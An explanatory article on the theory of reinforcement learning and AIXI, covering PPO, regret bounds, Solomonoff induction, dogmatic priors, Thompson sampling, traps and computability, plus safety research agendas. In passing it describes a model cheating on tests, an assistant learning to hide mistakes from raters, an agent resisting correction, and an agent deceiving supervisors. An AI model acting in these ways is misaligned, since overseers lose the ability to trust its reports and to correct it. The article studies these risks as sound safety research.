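Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, is simpler still. It also makes small changes based on data from the old policy, but replaces the limit on divergence with clipping. For each sampled action, PPO compares the new probability with the old one. If the action had a positive advantage, raising its probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, doesn't increase the objective any further. For an action that started at 10%, the increase stops once its probability reaches 12%. The probability can still rise past this limit, because updates based on other samples also affect it. PPO became popular because it was easy to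 use and worked well in experiments, and GRPO uses the same clipping.

### Theory for language models

Recent theory has asked how the base model affects what RL can learn. A model with one question and two possible answers shows the difficulty. Suppose only one answer is correct, and the model gives it a starting probability of *p*. An ordinary policy-gradient method, followed in very small steps and without sampling noise, changes this probability at the rate

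$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2p^2(1-p)^2$$

The correct answer always becomes more likely, so learning succeeds in the end. But when *p* is small, the rate is close to 2*p*², and progress is very slow. Reaching 50% takes about 54 units of time from 1%, and about 5,000 from 0.01%. GRPO gives rare successes more weight by dividing by the standard deviation, but it still has to sample one.

Dylan Foster, Zakaria Mhammedi and Dhruv Rohatgi proved a much more general result in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025). They studied algorithms that can use a language model only by sampling from it. Such an algorithm may need few rewards to learn which answers are good, but its running time has a lower limit that rises as good answers become rarer in the base model's samples. This fits the experiments in which RL gained little from problems the base model almost never solved.

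The proof assumes that training only reweights the base model's answers using a fixed set of features, and that some such reweighting gives the best policy. In actual RL training, features throughout the network can change. So the theorem is better evidence about why RL needs a good base model than about the limits of any particular system.

### Behaviour outside training, and the agent's goal

All of these theorems measure an agent by the rewards it receives in the environment where it learns, and none limits how it behaves in situations unlike its training. Jaksch and colleagues extend UCRL2 to an MDP that changes a known number of times, but their agent restarts its learning at scheduled times and keeps receiving rewards after each change. A language model with fixed parameters cannot restart its learning or receive rewards after its release.

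The theorems also don't establish which goal a network acquires. Two policies that behave identically throughout training earn the same reward and have the same regret, so no regret bound for the training environment could distinguish them, even though one might pursue a different goal in a new situation (goal misgeneralisation). Even a proof that deep RL always finds a policy with the highest possible training reward would not establish which goal that policy pursues in new situations.

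### Can testing replace proof?

Many practitioners would reply that engineers don't need a theorem if they can test the finished system. They can test the actual network rather than a simplified version of it, without knowing how it learned. They can also measure its performance in situations that were not part of training, if they think to include them.

Testing can also give a statistical guarantee. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 3,000 successes would put the rate below about 0.1%. This guarantee needs no assumption about the network or the diameter of its environment, but the tests must be a random sample of the situations in which people will use the system, and the system must behave the same way in tests as in use. The disputed results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how hard it can be to interpret a test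 when a model cheats.

Testing is easiest to justify when failures do little harm and can be reversed. If a coding agent breaks a program, its user can restore the previous version, and the developer can add the failure to the next round of tests. A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million tasks, but people could find and repair most of them. Simulators extend this approach to some physical systems. For example, engineers have trained a policy in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, before using it to fly a real helicopter.

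Irreversible failures must be much rarer. If a system will perform a million tasks and its developer wants the chance of even one disaster to be below 1%, the failure rate must be below about one in 100 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million tests without a failure. The developer would also have to run those tests where a disaster would do no harm, and that setting may differ from the real world in ways that matter. Monitoring after deployment can't make up for too few tests, because it would reveal a failure only after the damage was permanent.

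The risk of irreversible failures is a good reason to want a proof, but the existing proofs don't rule them out. The regret bound for UCRL2 becomes infinite exactly when the environment contains a trap, so it guarantees nothing in those cases. For now, a developer can reduce the danger more reliably by restricting what the agent can do, for example by requiring a person's approval before it deletes data or spends money.

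## What can be proved about AIXI?

Theorists have proved that AIXI learns to predict the results of its actions in every computable environment. They have also proved that it may act badly for its entire lifetime, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. How well AIXI acts depends on the universal machine that defines its prior.

### The error bound for prediction

Suppose a computable probability distribution μ generates an endless sequence of bits, and Solomonoff induction predicts each bit from the ones before it. At every step, take the difference between the predicted and the true probability that the next bit is 1, and square it. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives Solomonoff's bound on the expected total of these squares:

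$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[(\xi_t-\mu_t)^2\big]\;<\;\tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$$

Here $\xi_t$ is the predicted probability, $\mu_t$ is the true one and $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. The constant ½ ln 2 is about 0.347, so if $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits, the total stays below about 34.7. The expected number of steps at which the prediction is wrong by 0.1 or more is therefore below 3,500, even over an infinite future. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) gives the same constant. These figures omit a fixed term that a full derivation adds, which depends on the universal machine but not on μ.

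The proof relies on μ being one of the hypotheses in the mixture, with a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The mixture therefore gives every sequence at least that fraction of its true probability, so the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the mixture's can't exceed $K(\mu)\ln 2$. The expected value of this logarithm equals the sum, over all steps, of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the true and predicted probabilities. Each divergence is at least twice the squared error, which gives the factor of ½.

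*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states that if the sequence contains no randomness, the probabilities that Solomonoff induction gives to wrong bits add up to at most $K\ln 2$, or about 69 when $K$ is 100 bits. For noisy sequences, Hutter compares Solomonoff induction with a predictor that knows μ. If that predictor makes 500,000 errors on a source whose $K$ is 100 bits, Solomonoff induction makes at most about 8,400 more (1.7%).

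These results require the true distribution to be among the hypotheses, but the environment doesn't have to be an MDP, be ergodic or stay the same over time, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out.

For AIXI, the corresponding result holds only on-policy, meaning for the actions AIXI actually takes. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, but its estimates for other policies may stay wrong forever.

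### Optimal according to its own prior

A policy is Bayes-optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward under the agent's prior. AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, since its formula selects such a policy. Bayes-optimality doesn't establish how well AIXI will do in any particular environment.

A policy is self-optimising in a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best possible in every one of them. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over a class is self-optimising if the class allows any self-optimising policy, as the class of ergodic MDPs does.

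No policy does well in every computable environment. Suppose that in one environment, starting with L brings a reward of 1 forever and starting with R brings 0 forever, and that in another the effects are reversed. Whichever action brings 1 forever in one environment brings 0 forever in the other.

Hutter's theorem therefore covers a Bayesian agent that considers only ergodic MDPs. AIXI also considers environments with traps, so it may avoid a useful action because of a trap that doesn't exist. The theorem doesn't guarantee that AIXI will learn to act well, even if its real environment is an ergodic MDP.

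### The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Hutter proposed a formal measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and scored a policy π by

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_\nu^\pi$$

The sum runs over all computable environments ν, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the policy's value in ν, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simpler environments get more weight, as in AIXI's prior.

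AIXI has the highest possible score because the sum is the policy's expected value under the universal prior, which AIXI maximises. This is equivalent to saying that AIXI is Bayes-optimal.

No computable policy matches AIXI's score exactly, but some come arbitrarily close. For example, a program could store AIXI's choices for the first thousand steps in a table and choose any actions afterwards, if discounting made the later rewards negligible. But building the table would require knowing those choices. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

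*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify how those environments are weighted. This objection matters because the choice of universal machine determines which environments count as simple.

### One bit can decide a lifetime

The two-program example with a trap shows how much can depend on those weights. R has an expected reward of 0.2 per step, compared with 0.3 for L, because R ends all reward if program A is true. AIXI therefore always takes L. It predicts its own rewards perfectly, even if program B is true and R would give a reward of 1.

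On another universal machine, program B is 4 bits long instead of 5, so its normalised weight rises from 0.2 to 1/3. R is then worth 0.33 per step, so AIXI takes it immediately. If A is true, AIXI never receives another reward.

Any universal machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length, so changing the machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. For a predictor, each extra bit of complexity adds only about 0.35 to the bound on total squared error. A predictor sees the next bit whether or not it predicted it correctly, so evidence eventually outweighs a bad starting weight, but an agent that never takes action R gets no evidence about R.

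A Bayesian agent can also stop exploring in an environment without traps. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% belief that this change will never come, and its discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying the uncertain action once has an expected value of about 0.59, against 0.5 for ignoring it. After a failed attempt at step 100, the probability that the action will ever give a reward has dropped to 1/103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46. The agent therefore stops trying the action, and if the rewards start at step 1,000, it never discovers them.

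### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a badly chosen prior can hold AIXI to almost any fixed policy. They construct what they call a dogmatic prior as follows:

1. Choose any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and a small number ε, such as 0.01.
2. Define an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy. After the first departure from it, every reward is 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell.
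3. Make a new prior that gives this environment a weight of ½ and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2.

The new prior still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it is a universal prior. While the agent follows the policy, the hell environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. With ε = 0.01, the hell environment keeps about 99% of the weight. Departing from the policy earns no reward there, so the expected value of departing is at most about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI will follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

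Suppose AIXI earns one point for each bit it predicts correctly, and the chosen policy gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior would keep earning a third of a point per step on average, although random guessing would earn half a point. The same construction can keep AIXI in any MDP loop that gives some reward.

With ε = 0.01, programs written for the ordinary machine need only about 7 extra bits to run on the machine behind the dogmatic prior. Switching to that machine would raise a predictor's error bound by about 2.4, but it might make AIXI do nothing for the rest of its life.

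Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, which makes all policies equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime. The machine scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before passing them to the environment. Since every scrambling is equally likely, every action has the same expected results, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

These constructions also undermine the Legg-Hutter measure. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum when a different machine supplies the weights. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a machine that gives it a score close to the maximum.

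It is hard to exclude such machines as unnatural, even though their designers built the bias in. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translators to and from some reference machine, but then the result depends on which reference machine is chosen. They also report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive natural machines from the lengths of translators between machines, and found that the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

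### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the property does not distinguish AIXI from other policies.

If a rival policy does better in some environment than the policy of always choosing L, the rival must choose R at some point. Some computable environment reproduces the history up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent chooses L and 0 forever if it chooses R. The rival does worse in that environment. The same argument applies to any other policy, so no policy, however foolish, has a rival that does better in some environment and at least as well in all the others.

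### Thompson sampling

An agent is asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best value still achievable from its current position, in every environment of a class. The strong version requires the gap between these values to shrink to zero with probability 1. The weak version requires only the gap's average over time to shrink to zero with probability 1, and optimality in mean requires the expected gap to shrink to zero. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal.

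Thompson sampling explores enough to do better. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current beliefs. It follows the best policy for that environment for the length of its horizon, then draws again using its updated beliefs.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that a Thompson sampling agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The class can be all computable environments, and the guarantee holds for any prior that gives each of them some weight. The true environment never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps sampling it and trying the best policy for it.

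In the trap example, the agent has a 20% chance of drawing program B each time, and it takes R when it does. It has about a 1% chance of not having tried R after 20 draws. If B is true, the agent discovers this and earns 1 per step from then on. If A is true, it loses all future reward, but it still counts as asymptotically optimal because every action inside the trap is equally good. Under the original weights, its expected long-run reward is 0.2 per step, compared with 0.3 for AIXI.

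Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward even in environments without traps. Leike and colleagues describe a choice between many slot machines, say 1,001. One is known to give a reward of 0.99. Of the other 1,000, one gives 1 and the rest give nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Over 1,000 steps, the Bayes-optimal policy stays with the known machine and loses 10 points compared with perfect play. Thompson sampling loses about 500 while it looks for the best machine.

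Leike and colleagues also proved that the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step shrinks to zero. This requires a suitable discount function and a recoverable environment, meaning one in which an agent that has behaved badly can switch to the best policy and regain almost all of the value. That excludes environments with real traps. Neither result gives a rate of convergence, and Leike and colleagues think a concrete rate is unlikely for such a large class of environments.

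### The price of exploring everything

Cohen and colleagues proved that asymptotic optimality is dangerous. If the true environment offers no way to obtain nearly maximal reward forever, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

"Incapacitated" here means that the agent no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. That wouldn't matter to a chess program, which can't destroy itself anyway, but an autopilot or a person would lose much of their normal ability.

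The proof first shows that such an agent must try everything repeatedly. Suppose it tried some course of action ten times and then stopped. A computable environment exists that matches everything the agent has seen, but gives maximal reward forever after the eleventh attempt. The agent must become optimal in that environment too, so it can't stop after ten attempts or any other number. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.004%, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

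The theorem has a version for strong asymptotic optimality and a slightly weaker one for weak asymptotic optimality. Leike and colleagues had left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues state that it also tries everything. Practical deep RL systems have no guarantee of asymptotic optimality, so the theorem doesn't imply that they will be destroyed, but it shows that giving them this guarantee would be a bad safety goal. Cohen and colleagues propose letting a mentor do the exploring instead.

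### Is it a mistake to stop exploring?

This theorem makes AIXI's failure to explore look less like a defect. Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. In the trap example, AIXI gives up a 20% chance of a much higher income to avoid an 80% chance of ruin, and few people would call that irrational.

A defender of AIXI can also accept that its prior isn't neutral. Choosing a universal machine determines which ideas are simple to express, and so builds in some knowledge or prejudice about the world. If the prejudice is wrong, people can correct it by supplying data instead of waiting for AIXI to experiment. For example, if an operator takes R on AIXI's behalf and the reward is 1, that observation rules out program A, and AIXI will choose R from then on.

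This remedy works only if someone can run the experiment safely. If program A is true, an operator who chooses R ends all reward, unless they first try it in a simulation that resembles the real environment closely enough. A finite amount of data also cannot overcome every bad prior. A dogmatic prior could put its weight on an environment where only a departure made after the supplied data ends leads to hell, and the data would be no evidence against that environment.

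The defence therefore shows that AIXI can be rational when it declines to explore, but doesn't guarantee that it performs well. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no optimality property that is both non-trivial and independent of the choice of machine. They describe AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence.

AIXI's prediction guarantee requires much weaker assumptions about the environment than the guarantees for tabular RL, but the tabular algorithms have stronger guarantees about how they act.

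| Agent or method | What the proofs guarantee | What they assume | What remains unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI, as a predictor | Its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value | A computable environment | Estimates for actions it doesn't take |
| AIXI, as an agent | The highest expected reward under its own prior | Nothing further, since this is its definition | Performance in any particular environment |
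| Bayesian agent for a restricted class | Average reward approaches the best possible | The class allows a self-optimising policy, as ergodic MDPs do | Environments outside the class |
| Thompson sampling | Expected value approaches the best still achievable | A countable class that contains the true environment | Traps, and any time limit on learning |
| Tabular Q-learning | Estimates converge to the true Q-values | A finite MDP, endless trials of every action in every state, and suitable step sizes | Losses during learning |
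| Tabular UCRL2 | Regret grows roughly with the square root of time | A finite MDP with a finite diameter | Environments with traps |
| RL with fixed linear features | Value estimates for a fixed policy converge | The algorithm samples states as often as that policy visits them | Off-policy learning, which can diverge |
| Deep RL | No general guarantee of convergence, though some very wide networks have one | Networks that change little during training | Most networks that learn new features |
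| TRPO's theoretical update | The new policy has a higher expected return | The predicted gain exceeds the penalty | The larger steps that practical versions take |

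## What do researchers find missing, and why does that lead some to an uncomputable agent?

Agent-foundations researchers who work on AIXI mostly accept that deep RL produces capable agents, but they think it lacks a theory that predicts how such an agent will behave in situations where nobody can undo its mistakes. AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation built around the theory of AIXI, hopes to supply part of what is missing. Much of the recent case for this approach comes from two of its researchers, Aram Ebtekar and Cole Wyeth.

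### The gap in the theory of deep RL

Deep networks often do well on inputs unlike those they trained on, and no accepted theory explains why. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) calls it misleading to explain this, as people sometimes do, by saying that a large enough network can approximate any function, because even histograms have that property. A method that can fit any data can also fit it in a way that fails on the next example.

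Vanessa Kosoy (2023) argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that, without a theory, experiments give little confidence about systems that differ in scale, architecture or training algorithm from those tested. Her research programme aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents.

Traps make the problem worse. Textbook RL theory usually assumes that there are none, and AIXI Labs argues that it therefore misses the central question of how an agent generalises around traps. People can learn to avoid cliffs without jumping off any, and an agent would likewise have to learn about traps from safer evidence, such as a warning. Kosoy adds that efficient learning algorithms exist for some kinds of MDP without traps, but once traps are possible, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for every case. This holds even for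 an agent that considers only a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

AIXI Labs also wants to know how people can teach an agent to act with some autonomy without the agent corrupting the teaching. Suppose users rate an assistant's work, and the assistant learns to hide its mistakes from them. Its ratings no longer reflect what the users want, and further training makes it better at hiding mistakes. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth points out that an agent may also prevent people from correcting it. In that case the failed teaching is a trap, because the teachers can't try again.

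Researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, also want an account of how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and about calculations it has no time to finish. AIXI doesn't provide this either.

### Why data alone can't explain generalisation

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that any explanation of generalisation has to start from a preference that the data can't supply. In their example, a function f assigns a number from 0 to 18 to each number from 0 to 18. A learner has seen that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0).

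Each of the 16 unseen inputs could have any of 19 outputs, so $19^{16}$ functions, or about 288 quintillion, still fit the observations. Each possible value of f(0), from 0 to 18, occurs in exactly $19^{15}$ of them. A learner that starts by treating all functions as equally likely therefore gives each value a probability of 1/19, just as it did before it saw any data. This is a simple case of the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that a learner that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others.

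Most people would guess that f(x) = x, and so f(0) = 0. But the following function also fits all three observations, and it gives f(0) = 9:

$$f_2(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)\pmod{19}$$

In statistical learning theory, the advice is to choose from a small class of functions, because a large class will contain some that fit the data by accident. There are only 361 linear functions here, including f(x) = x, compared with 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. But there are also exactly 361 functions of the form $x^3-4x^2+ax+b$, including $f_2$. This class looks contrived, but it is as small as the linear one, so the advice gives no reason to prefer the linear class.

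Experience with earlier problems doesn't help, because the same counting argument applies to sequences of problems. After a learner has seen the complete solutions to a thousand problems, every possible function is still the solution to the next one in an equal number of the possible sequences.

Evolution has the same difficulty. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population in which each creature computes one fixed function, and every possible function is equally common. Each day the creatures receive one input, and only those that give the right output survive. After three days, all the survivors have the right outputs for the first three inputs, but only 1 in 19 survives the fourth day, which is no better than chance. They suggest that real evolution did better because chemistry produces simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

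### From No Free Lunch to Solomonoff induction

People can disagree about which functions are simple, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe them, so preferring simple functions doesn't solve the problem. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore replace simplicity with accessibility, an idea they take from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. A prediction method is accessible if a short program can produce it using the information the learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long but accessible to a computer with internet access, which can download it with a one-line command. Next year's sports results are inaccessible because no short command retrieves them.

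Let *q* stand for all the information the learner has, such as a snapshot of the web, and let $M^q$ be Solomonoff induction with access to *q*. Their main theorem compares it with a rival predictor whose code is *p*:

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\;MI^q(p:x)+c$$

*L* is a predictor's total loss on the data *x*, measured in bits. A predictor loses 1 bit at a step if it gives the correct next bit a probability of 50%, and nothing if it gives it 100%. The first term on the right is the amount of information about *x* that the rival's code contains and *q* doesn't. The constant *c* depends only on the universal machine. If someone has hidden 100 bits of the answers in the rival's code, the rival can win by at most 100 bits plus *c*, even over a million steps. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information from nothing.

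In the example with 19 numbers, a short program could choose f(x) = x from the single observation f(4) = 4. No accessible method would choose $f_2$ without all three observations, because the method's code would otherwise have to contain the equivalent of those observations.

A predictor with this guarantee can't be computable. For any computable predictor, a programmer can write a second program that runs it and then outputs whichever bit it gave the lower probability. The predictor loses at least 1 bit at every step on the resulting sequence. Another computable predictor can run that second program and lose nothing, so the gap between the two grows without limit. Researchers who want a learner that is competitive with every computable method therefore have to accept an uncomputable one.

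The theorem shows that no accessible method will predict much better than Solomonoff induction, but not that Solomonoff induction will predict accurately. It also covers only prediction, and AIXI has to act. A dogmatic prior can add only a few bits to a predictor's loss and still fix an agent's behaviour for life, so the theorem doesn't solve the problem of traps.

It also does not establish that neural networks learn in this way. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that a wide network with randomly set parameters often computes a function that a much narrower network could compute. That suggests some bias toward simplicity, but a narrow network is not the same as a short program. They leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs and how practical training methods affect it.

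### In what sense AIXI is uncomputable

A function is computable if some program always finishes with the right answer. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not computable on any universal machine. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose a program computes AIXI's policy. A programmer could then write a hostile environment that runs this program and gives a reward of 0 while the agent follows the policy. After the first departure, every reward is 1.
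2. The hostile environment is computable, so AIXI's prior gives it some weight, say 0.001.
3. AIXI earns nothing in this environment. Because it learns to predict the results of its own actions, its estimate of its future reward approaches 0 and eventually falls below 0.001.
4. The hostile environment has predicted everything correctly so far, so its weight is still at least 0.001. By AIXI's own calculation, departing from the policy is therefore worth at least 0.001, which is more than following it. AIXI would depart, so the program doesn't compute AIXI's policy after all.

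Some uncomputable functions are still limit computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer. For example, no program can decide for every program whether it will halt. But a program can guess "no", run the other program, and change its guess to "yes" if it halts. The guess is eventually right and changes at most once, although nobody watching can be sure that a "no" is final. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, because otherwise researchers could never approximate it.

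Solomonoff induction meets this standard. A program can run all possible programs for longer and longer, adding up the weights of those that have reproduced the data so far, and its predictions approach those of exact Solomonoff induction.

Exact ties cause difficulty for AIXI. Improving estimates will eventually show which of L and R has the higher value, unless the values are equal. In that case, the order of the estimates may keep switching, and the recommended action may never settle. Either action would be fine, but no program can confirm in general that there is a tie. An agent that accepts any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best avoids the problem, and the margin can shrink towards zero over time.

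Leike and Hutter also had to change how AIXI counts rewards. Some programs in its prior stop producing output, which the agent can interpret as the environment ending. For an infinite horizon, Hutter's original definition counted only the rewards in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the original definition, the agent takes the 0.01, but the revised definition counts every reward, so the agent takes the 1.

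The table gives upper limits on how hard each agent is to compute, for an infinite horizon with a suitable discount function. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program will halt.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, revised definition | Limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable |
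| AIXI, original definition | Limit computable with a stronger oracle | Limit computable with a halting oracle |

Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, state that AIXI is not limit computable, but their detailed results under the revised definition are slightly weaker. They prove that the optimal policy is not limit computable in one specially constructed environment, but their results for AIXI with its own prior don't rule out limit computability. The usual summary, that AIXI is uncomputable but a near-optimal version is limit computable, still holds.

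They also constructed a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal, which AIXI is not. It mostly behaves like AIXI but explores whenever the amount it expects to learn exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues implies that such thorough exploration would be dangerous in a world with traps.

Limit computability is still far from providing a usable algorithm, because a real agent has to act at some point and can't know whether its current guess is close to the final answer.

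### The case for studying the ideal first

Kosoy compares the role of theory in AI alignment to its role in cryptography. Engineers can use a security proof to learn which assumptions to check, even though the proof doesn't protect a system from someone who uses their birthday as a password. Theory can also help people who never calculate with it, as concepts like heat and temperature help an engineer think about engines.

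Wyeth has provisionally adopted a position that AIXI Labs calls the "modest stance". On this view, AIXI is the simplest model that still includes the difficulties of aligning a superintelligence. This stance doesn't require him to claim that AIXI is the correct theory of intelligence, or that anyone should build it. A simpler model, such as an MDP with no traps, would omit the situations that worry safety researchers. AIXI can learn about any computable environment, including one in which it could gain by deceiving its supervisors.

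AIXI Labs would prefer to study efficient algorithms with proven guarantees in such general environments, but nobody has any. Some of the problems are intractable in the worst case, so no algorithm can be guaranteed to solve them all quickly and correctly. Deep learning works without such a guarantee, using learned heuristics that succeed on many of the cases that matter in practice. The organisation concludes that a safety theory built directly on provably efficient algorithms would essentially have to replace deep learning. Researchers would need a new learning method that they could analyse and that worked well enough for developers to use.

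This is a good argument against waiting for efficient algorithms with worst-case guarantees. It doesn't rule out a theory of how deep learning behaves in typical cases, and it doesn't show that results about AIXI will apply to trained networks.

Wyeth also thinks AIXI describes agents at a useful level of detail, because researchers can consider changes to its predictive model, reward signal and planning procedure separately. He sees a partial match with today's systems, since a pretrained language model is roughly a predictive model whose inner workings are hard to read, and RL then trains it on explicit rewards. But he concedes that RL produces a policy with no visible planning step, so the theory may overstate how much access developers have.

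Kosoy makes a stronger claim for theory. She argues that if researchers don't understand some aspect of intelligent agency, an AI without it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AI systems, and an AI with it is probably misaligned, because alignment is unlikely to arise by accident. People who hope to rely on limited, closely supervised agents can reject the first half of this argument, since they aren't asking one AI to protect everyone.

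### Does a result about AIXI cover its approximations?

A theorem about AIXI doesn't automatically apply to an agent that can run on a computer. Even an agent whose value is within ε of optimal may still behave differently from the optimal agent. In the earlier trap example, L was worth 0.3 per step and R, which carried an 80% chance of permanent ruin, was worth 0.2. An agent within 0.01 of optimal would have to avoid R, but an agent within 0.15 could choose it.

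Small risks are even harder to rule out. If the best possible value is 1, an action with a 1% chance of losing everything may lower the expected value by only 0.01. An agent with an ε of 0.05 could take that action and still count as near-optimal. A researcher who wants to use a safety result about AIXI therefore has to prove it again for the approximation, or show that ε is small enough to rule out the dangers in question.

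AIXI Labs expects its conclusions to carry over partly because it believes that RL agents with long horizons become more like AIXI as they become more powerful, though it acknowledges that this claim needs a more rigorous argument. A commenter on its announcement argues that theorists can probably define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but that this doesn't show that the systems companies actually train will do so.

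The same commenter argues that AIXI solves the wrong problem. Developers use reward as a signal of what they want, while AIXI treats reward as the thing to maximise. A better ideal might be an assistance game, in which the agent tries to work out what a person wants and help them get it.

### What limited computing time changes

A bounded agent faces problems that AIXI doesn't, such as logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what the agent already knows but that it hasn't had time to work out. For example, an agent may know how to compute the trillionth digit of π without knowing the digit. Demski has argued that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic model of bounded reasoning because it leaves out this uncertainty.

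Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, gives probabilities to such facts. It works like a betting market on mathematical statements, where the price of a bet is the statement's probability. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount. If no fast method can find a pattern in the digits of π, the algorithm should learn to give a probability near 10% that a distant digit is 7, until it has had time to calculate that digit. Unlike Solomonoff induction, logical induction is computable, although it is far too slow to use.

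Kosoy doesn't think logical induction fills the gap. Its guarantees concern beliefs and don't establish how well an agent achieves its goals. They apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long learning takes. The algorithm also learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, whereas an efficient agent would choose which calculations to run.

Limited computing time also changes what an agent can learn from data. Suppose a secure random-number generator turns a secret 128-bit key into a billion bits. Solomonoff induction would soon predict nearly all of them, because the generator and its key fit in a short program, but a practical predictor would do no better than guessing. In 2026, Marc Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can find in data, and the generator's output has almost no structure of this kind.

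The difference between limited and unlimited computing power matters for safety. Encryption can keep a secret from any realistic agent, but an agent with unlimited computing power could often recover a short key. Someone who took AIXI literally might wrongly conclude that encryption is useless against a superintelligence.

Self-play is a second example. The rules of Go fit in a short program, so an agent with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from practice games, but AlphaZero owed its strength to them. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with infinite computation, even Plato might have discovered the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They leave the trade-off between computing time and data outside the scope of their paper.

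Defenders of AIXI can reply that it describes the limit as computing power grows, and that nobody yet knows which constraints will matter most for future systems. This argument is reasonable when AIXI is used to warn about what a very capable agent might do, but much less convincing when it is used to support a guarantee, which has to cover the bounded agent that developers deploy.

### Kosoy's search for an efficient version

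Kosoy also starts from AIXI but wants algorithms that run in a reasonable time. One of her goals is a "frugal universal prior", which would have these properties:

- It favours hypotheses that are simpler to describe.
- It is rich enough for sophisticated models of the real world.
- The agent can find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis in a feasible amount of time.
- If there are no traps, a feasible algorithm can learn with a good regret bound.

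AIXI's prior has only the first two properties, and existing efficient algorithms for MDPs usually lack both. Realistic environments have far too many states to treat separately, so an efficient agent has to use their structure. Kosoy suggests several mathematical languages that could describe this structure, for example by building a large environment out of parts that don't interact.

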